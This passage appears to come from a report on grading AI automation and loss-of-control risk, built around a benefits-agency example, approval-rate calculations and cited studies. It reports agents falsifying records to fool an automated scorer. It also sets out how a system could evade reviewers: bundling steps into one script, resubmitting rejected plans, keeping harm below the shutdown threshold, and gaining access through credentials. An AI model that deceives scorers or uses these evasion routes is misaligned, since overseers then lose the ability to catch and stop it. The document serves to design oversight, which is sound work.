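People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can withdraw a system. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than human investigators, but people would have read the same records. An organisation that plans to rely on withdrawal should therefore keep logs that the AI system can't alter.

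The benefits agency could also test whether withdrawing the model would work by turning it off for a week each year and counting how many claims staff decided correctly without it. If they managed only 250 instead of the usual 2,500, the agency could not stop using the model without leaving thousands of households waiting for money, even though it had the formal right to stop.

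## Which grades give a system power it could use

A system's usable power is what it could bring about, if its outputs turned against its operators' interests, before someone noticed and stopped it. This depends on how much harm the system can do in a day, how long people take to notice and stop it, and what continues after it is stopped. A grader can assess usable power for any deployment without settling whether integration decides who would win a conflict between people and AI.

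*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses two similar measures. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the system from doing more and by halting what it has already started. For example, an agency could switch its model off in a minute and still have hundreds of wrongful denials in the post. Both measures apply in the same way whether the cause is a hidden aim or an ordinary malfunction.

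### One faulty update under four arrangements

Suppose again that a faulty update makes 600 of the benefits agency's 2,000 monthly denials wrong, or about 30 each working day. The total number of denials stays normal, so nobody suspects a fault until appeals expose it after 30 working days. The catch rates and delays below are illustrative, except for the 12 percent, which comes from the agency's own test.

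| Arrangement | Wrongful denials sent each day | Working days until someone stops it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that caseworkers adopt in three of four disagreements | 22.5 | 30 | 675 |
| Approval by officers who stop 90 percent | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Approval by officers who stop 12 percent | 26.4 | 30 | about 790 |
| No review | 30 | 30 | 900 |

In this example, trusted advice does three-quarters as much damage as unreviewed action, although it may be four levels lower on the ten-level scale. Genuine approval cuts the daily harm to a tenth, but it limits the total damage mainly by ending the problem on the first day, because officers who reject 27 denials in a morning will tell someone.

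Weak approval could also give a warning. The agency's officers normally reject about one denial a day, and after the update they would reject more than four. If a supervisor checked that count every week and stopped the model, the total would fall from about 790 to about 130. Inattentive reviewers are therefore more useful for detecting a repeated fault than for stopping it, if somebody counts their rejections.

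None of this brings the benefits model near a strategic advantage. Stix and colleagues set the lower limit for loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. They searched 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars, all of them above that limit. They acknowledge that money is an imperfect proxy for severity and persistence. If the benefits model misdirected every payment the agency makes, the total would take 29 years to reach $1.4 billion.

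### When the stakes outweigh the level

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that affect how severe a loss of control could be: how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it is allowed to do there. The level of automation is at most part of the third feature. Stix and colleagues compare two military uses of AI, transcribing old documents and selecting targets. The transcription system could run without review and still be safer than the targeting system.

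An office spam filter is at level 8 on the ten-level scale, because it acts on every message and people find out what it did only if they look. If it turned against the office, it could hide important emails. But staff would complain within hours, the messages would still be in a folder, and an administrator could turn the filter off. A filter covering a whole country's email could do much more harm in the week before an election.

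An AI system at level 4 might advise a head of government correctly for years, then report that a rival is about to launch missiles and recommend striking first. She has 20 minutes to decide and no other analysis. If she accepts the recommendation, a single output will have started a war, and finding an error the next morning would not undo it.

Quick detection can replace prior approval when actions are reversible, as the filter's are. It comes too late for irreversible actions, where the only protection is someone who can check the proposal before it takes effect. The head of government has the formal power to do this, but she has nothing to check the recommendation against.

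### What weak approval is worth

A system would usually need several steps to gain much power. If a plan needs *n* separate approvals, and reviewers independently catch a share *c* of bad proposals, the chance that the whole plan passes unnoticed is

(1 − *c*)^*n*

Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, a plan that needs ten dangerous commands approved would succeed about 23 percent of the time. If reviewers stopped only 5 percent, roughly the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts, the plan would succeed about 60 percent of the time. If they stopped 90 percent, it would succeed once in ten billion attempts.

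Even poor reviewers, who catch a given harmful step only 13.6 percent of the time, have a 77 percent chance of catching at least one step in a ten-step plan. A system trying to avoid notice therefore has a reason to pack all ten steps into a single script, which reduces the chance of being caught to 13.6 percent. A grader should count the approvals in the shortest harmful plan, since the usual way of doing the work may involve more.

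#### Reviewers who miss the same things

Dung and Mai (2025) point out that layers of protection help only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. Suppose reviewers catch 68 percent of the steps in the one plan in five that looks suspicious, and none in the other four, which look like routine work. Reviewers still catch 13.6 percent of steps on average, but about 80 percent of plans now get through.

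Good reviewers lose even more when they share blind spots. If ten reviewers all recognise the same nine kinds of plan out of ten and always miss the tenth, each still recognises 90 percent on average, but one plan in ten gets past all of them. If they erred independently, only one in ten billion would. Ghanem argues that the same thing happens when one model writes, defends and tests software, because all three stages share its blind spots.

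If each reviewer looks for something different, the group can also catch more problems than it would if the reviewers' errors were merely independent. One might check who receives the money, another how the system got its access, and a third whether the request matches the original task. Giving ten people the same checklist is much less effective.

#### What happens after a rejection

The calculation also assumes that one rejection ends the plan. In many offices, a rejected proposal is resubmitted with better wording. The next table shows how often a ten-step plan succeeds if the office investigates only after the first, second or third rejection, assuming each new attempt faces the same catch rate.

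| Catch rate | First rejection | Second rejection | Third rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| 13.6% | 23% | 55% | 78% |
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 180 million |

If the office never investigates why a system keeps trying, every plan eventually succeeds. Success would take about 12 attempts on average with the weaker reviewers in the middle row and 100 with the best ones, so even excellent reviewers only delay a persistent system.

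An investigation may also start too late. By the time a reviewer rejects the eighth step, the first seven have already taken effect, and one of them may have created a new account. The office should therefore reopen earlier approvals whenever it finds a seriously bad proposal.

### Many copies of one model

A grade describes one kind of decision in one workplace, so it does not show whether other workplaces would fail at the same time. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this danger a "correlated automation failure". In his account, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into conditions they were not trained for. Their failures disturb other systems, which then fail too, until people can no longer recover.

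Fifty benefits agencies would get the same grades whether they used 50 unrelated models or 50 copies of one, but the copies could all fail at once. If each agency has a 2 percent chance of a serious model failure in a given year, there will be an average of one failure a year in either case. The chance of ten or more failures in the same year is less than one in ten million with unrelated models, while copies that always fail together have a 2 percent chance of failing at all 50 agencies. If each agency pays out $4 million a month, the shared model controls $200 million a month and could misdirect $1.4 billion in seven months.

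This can happen even if every agency is careful. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Buying from different suppliers gives limited protection because their models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

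The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 percent would have got none.

That comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because competent human recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one counts as independence and on which models and questions one includes. Many models will get a hard question wrong simply because it is hard.

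*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was, using the other 36 models for each pair among the 38 studied. The pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On a scale where 1 is the most excess agreement possible, pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and those with the least similar averaged 0.086. An agency that chooses a second model for its different behaviour, and not just its different brand, may therefore cut the excess shared errors by about half, but it would not eliminate them.

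Christiano's scenario also includes AI systems that seek influence and stop cooperating once people can no longer recover. One objection is that systems with a lot of influence have a lot to lose from a catastrophe, so they might restrain one another. Similarly, the world's leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but we don't expect them to. The objection is strongest for systems with separate interests that would have to agree on a plan. It is weaker for copies of one model, which could all act the same way without a plan if they misread the same signal.

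### The cost of stopping

The test is when someone would stop the system, which can be long after they notice the fault. If the benefits agency has kept only ten caseworkers, turning the model off leaves 9,000 claims a month undecided and delays $3.6 million in payments. The faulty update wrongly denies 600 households about $240,000 a month. A manager could reasonably leave the model running while the supplier works on a repair. With 100 caseworkers, she could turn it off the afternoon she noticed the fault.

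People who depend on a system therefore have reason to keep it running even when it does harm, as long as shutting it down would do more harm. A model with aims of its own could deliberately keep the harm below that level, whereas a malfunctioning model would do so only by luck.

Christiano described the extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way of getting it done. The AI workers could also stop people from reversing the delegation. Since the AI workers would be doing almost everything, nearly everyone whose cooperation mattered would oppose a reversal.

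Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, separates these two obstacles, dependency and active opposition, from three earlier ones: competition, lobbying by people who profit, and real doubt about whether anything is wrong. The earlier three delay a correction, while dependency and opposition could make the situation permanent. His historical example of dependency is farming, which arguably made most people's lives worse but was hard to give up once people had forgotten how to hunt and gather.

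An office can come to depend on a system quickly, because a single budget can cut the caseworkers who could do the work without it. Dependence on farming grew much more slowly, as farming spread over thousands of years. A grader should record what harm a month without the system would do, alongside who can stop a decision.

### Access that comes with the job

A system can also gain power that isn't tied to any decision on the grading sheet. Suppose the agency asks a coding agent to fix a fault in its payment software. An engineer approves every change to the code, so the agent is at level 5. To test the repair, the agent needs the password to the payment database. Nobody thinks of holding a password as a decision, so the agent's access to the database gets no grade.

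Some kinds of access are especially risky because they lead to more access. Stix and colleagues note that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could give itself more computing power or raise its own privileges.

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) proposes working backwards from the harm by listing the wrong actions an AI might choose and the access and permissions each would require, then removing those the correct action doesn't need. Its example is a task involving documents in which some lines lack their security markings. At the benefits agency, the coding agent could test its repair on a copy of the database with invented claimants, so it would no longer need the password.

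Some consequences may be beyond the agency's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. If the benefits model sends instructions to a bank's agent, the agency can shut down its own model but not the bank's.

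### People who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group of people could use AI to seize power. In the past, such leaders needed soldiers to carry weapons and officials to run the state, and could be stopped if enough of those people refused. If AI systems did that work and obeyed the leaders, this check would disappear.

Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officials, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.6 percent. If the government automates the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 60 percent, though the grade for the order itself would stay the same.

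Davidson and colleagues are concerned with human leaders, but the same officials would also obstruct an AI system that issued harmful orders of its own. The system would need people to move the fuel, open the doors and fire the weapons unless it controlled the vehicles and locks as well as the paperwork.

Human refusal is an unreliable check, as Robodebt showed. People also follow their colleagues, so the officials' choices would not be fully independent. If all 100 did whatever their commander did, they would carry out the order 95 percent of the time.

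AI systems could refuse too, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build them not to help with coups. That might work better than relying on frightened officials. But copies of one model would tend to refuse or comply together, and whoever can retrain the model could remove the refusal from all of them at once.

### Two countries with the same average

Two imaginary countries each use AI in 100 kinds of public decision. Both have the same spread of levels on the ten-level scale, with an average of 5.

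| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions at level 4 | 75 | 75 |
| Decisions at level 8 | 25 | 25 |
| Examples at level 8 | Spam filtering, street lighting, library loans | Benefit payments, electricity supply, military fuel deliveries, staff passwords |
| Models in use | Ten that behave differently | Copies of one |
| Staff who could take over | Most of those needed | Hardly any |
| Access beyond the task | Little | The password system opens the others |

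An AI system that turned against its operators would start from a far stronger position in Country B than in Country A. In Country A, some streets might be dark for a night, whereas in Country B one bad update could stop payments, cut the power and send fuel to the wrong bases, while locking out the engineers who would have to fix it.

Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which a capable AI system has, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. Country B would reach that state with a much less capable system than Country A would. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military pressure to push societies towards this state, and they think most paths from there end badly, although they give no probabilities.

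The strongest objection to any total, even one that weights each decision by its stakes, is that power depends on combinations, and whoever writes the formula has to decide in advance how the parts combine. Resetting a staff password harms nobody by itself, so a formula based on stakes would give it almost no weight, but in Country B it gives access to everything else. A capable system would look for the easiest route to power, which could be one the grader never thought of. The test for usable power has the same weakness, because someone has to imagine what the system would try.

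The two countries can still be ranked without a formula because Country B is equal or worse on every line of the table. Suppose a third country used AI only for street lights and libraries, ran both on one model, and kept none of the staff who used to run them. It would be worse than Country A, but comparing it with a country that ran its electricity supply on several models and kept its engineers would depend on how the grader weighed shared failure against stakes. In such cases, the grader should publish each line separately, along with the most damaging plan anyone could find, the approvals that plan would need, and how long it would take to stop.
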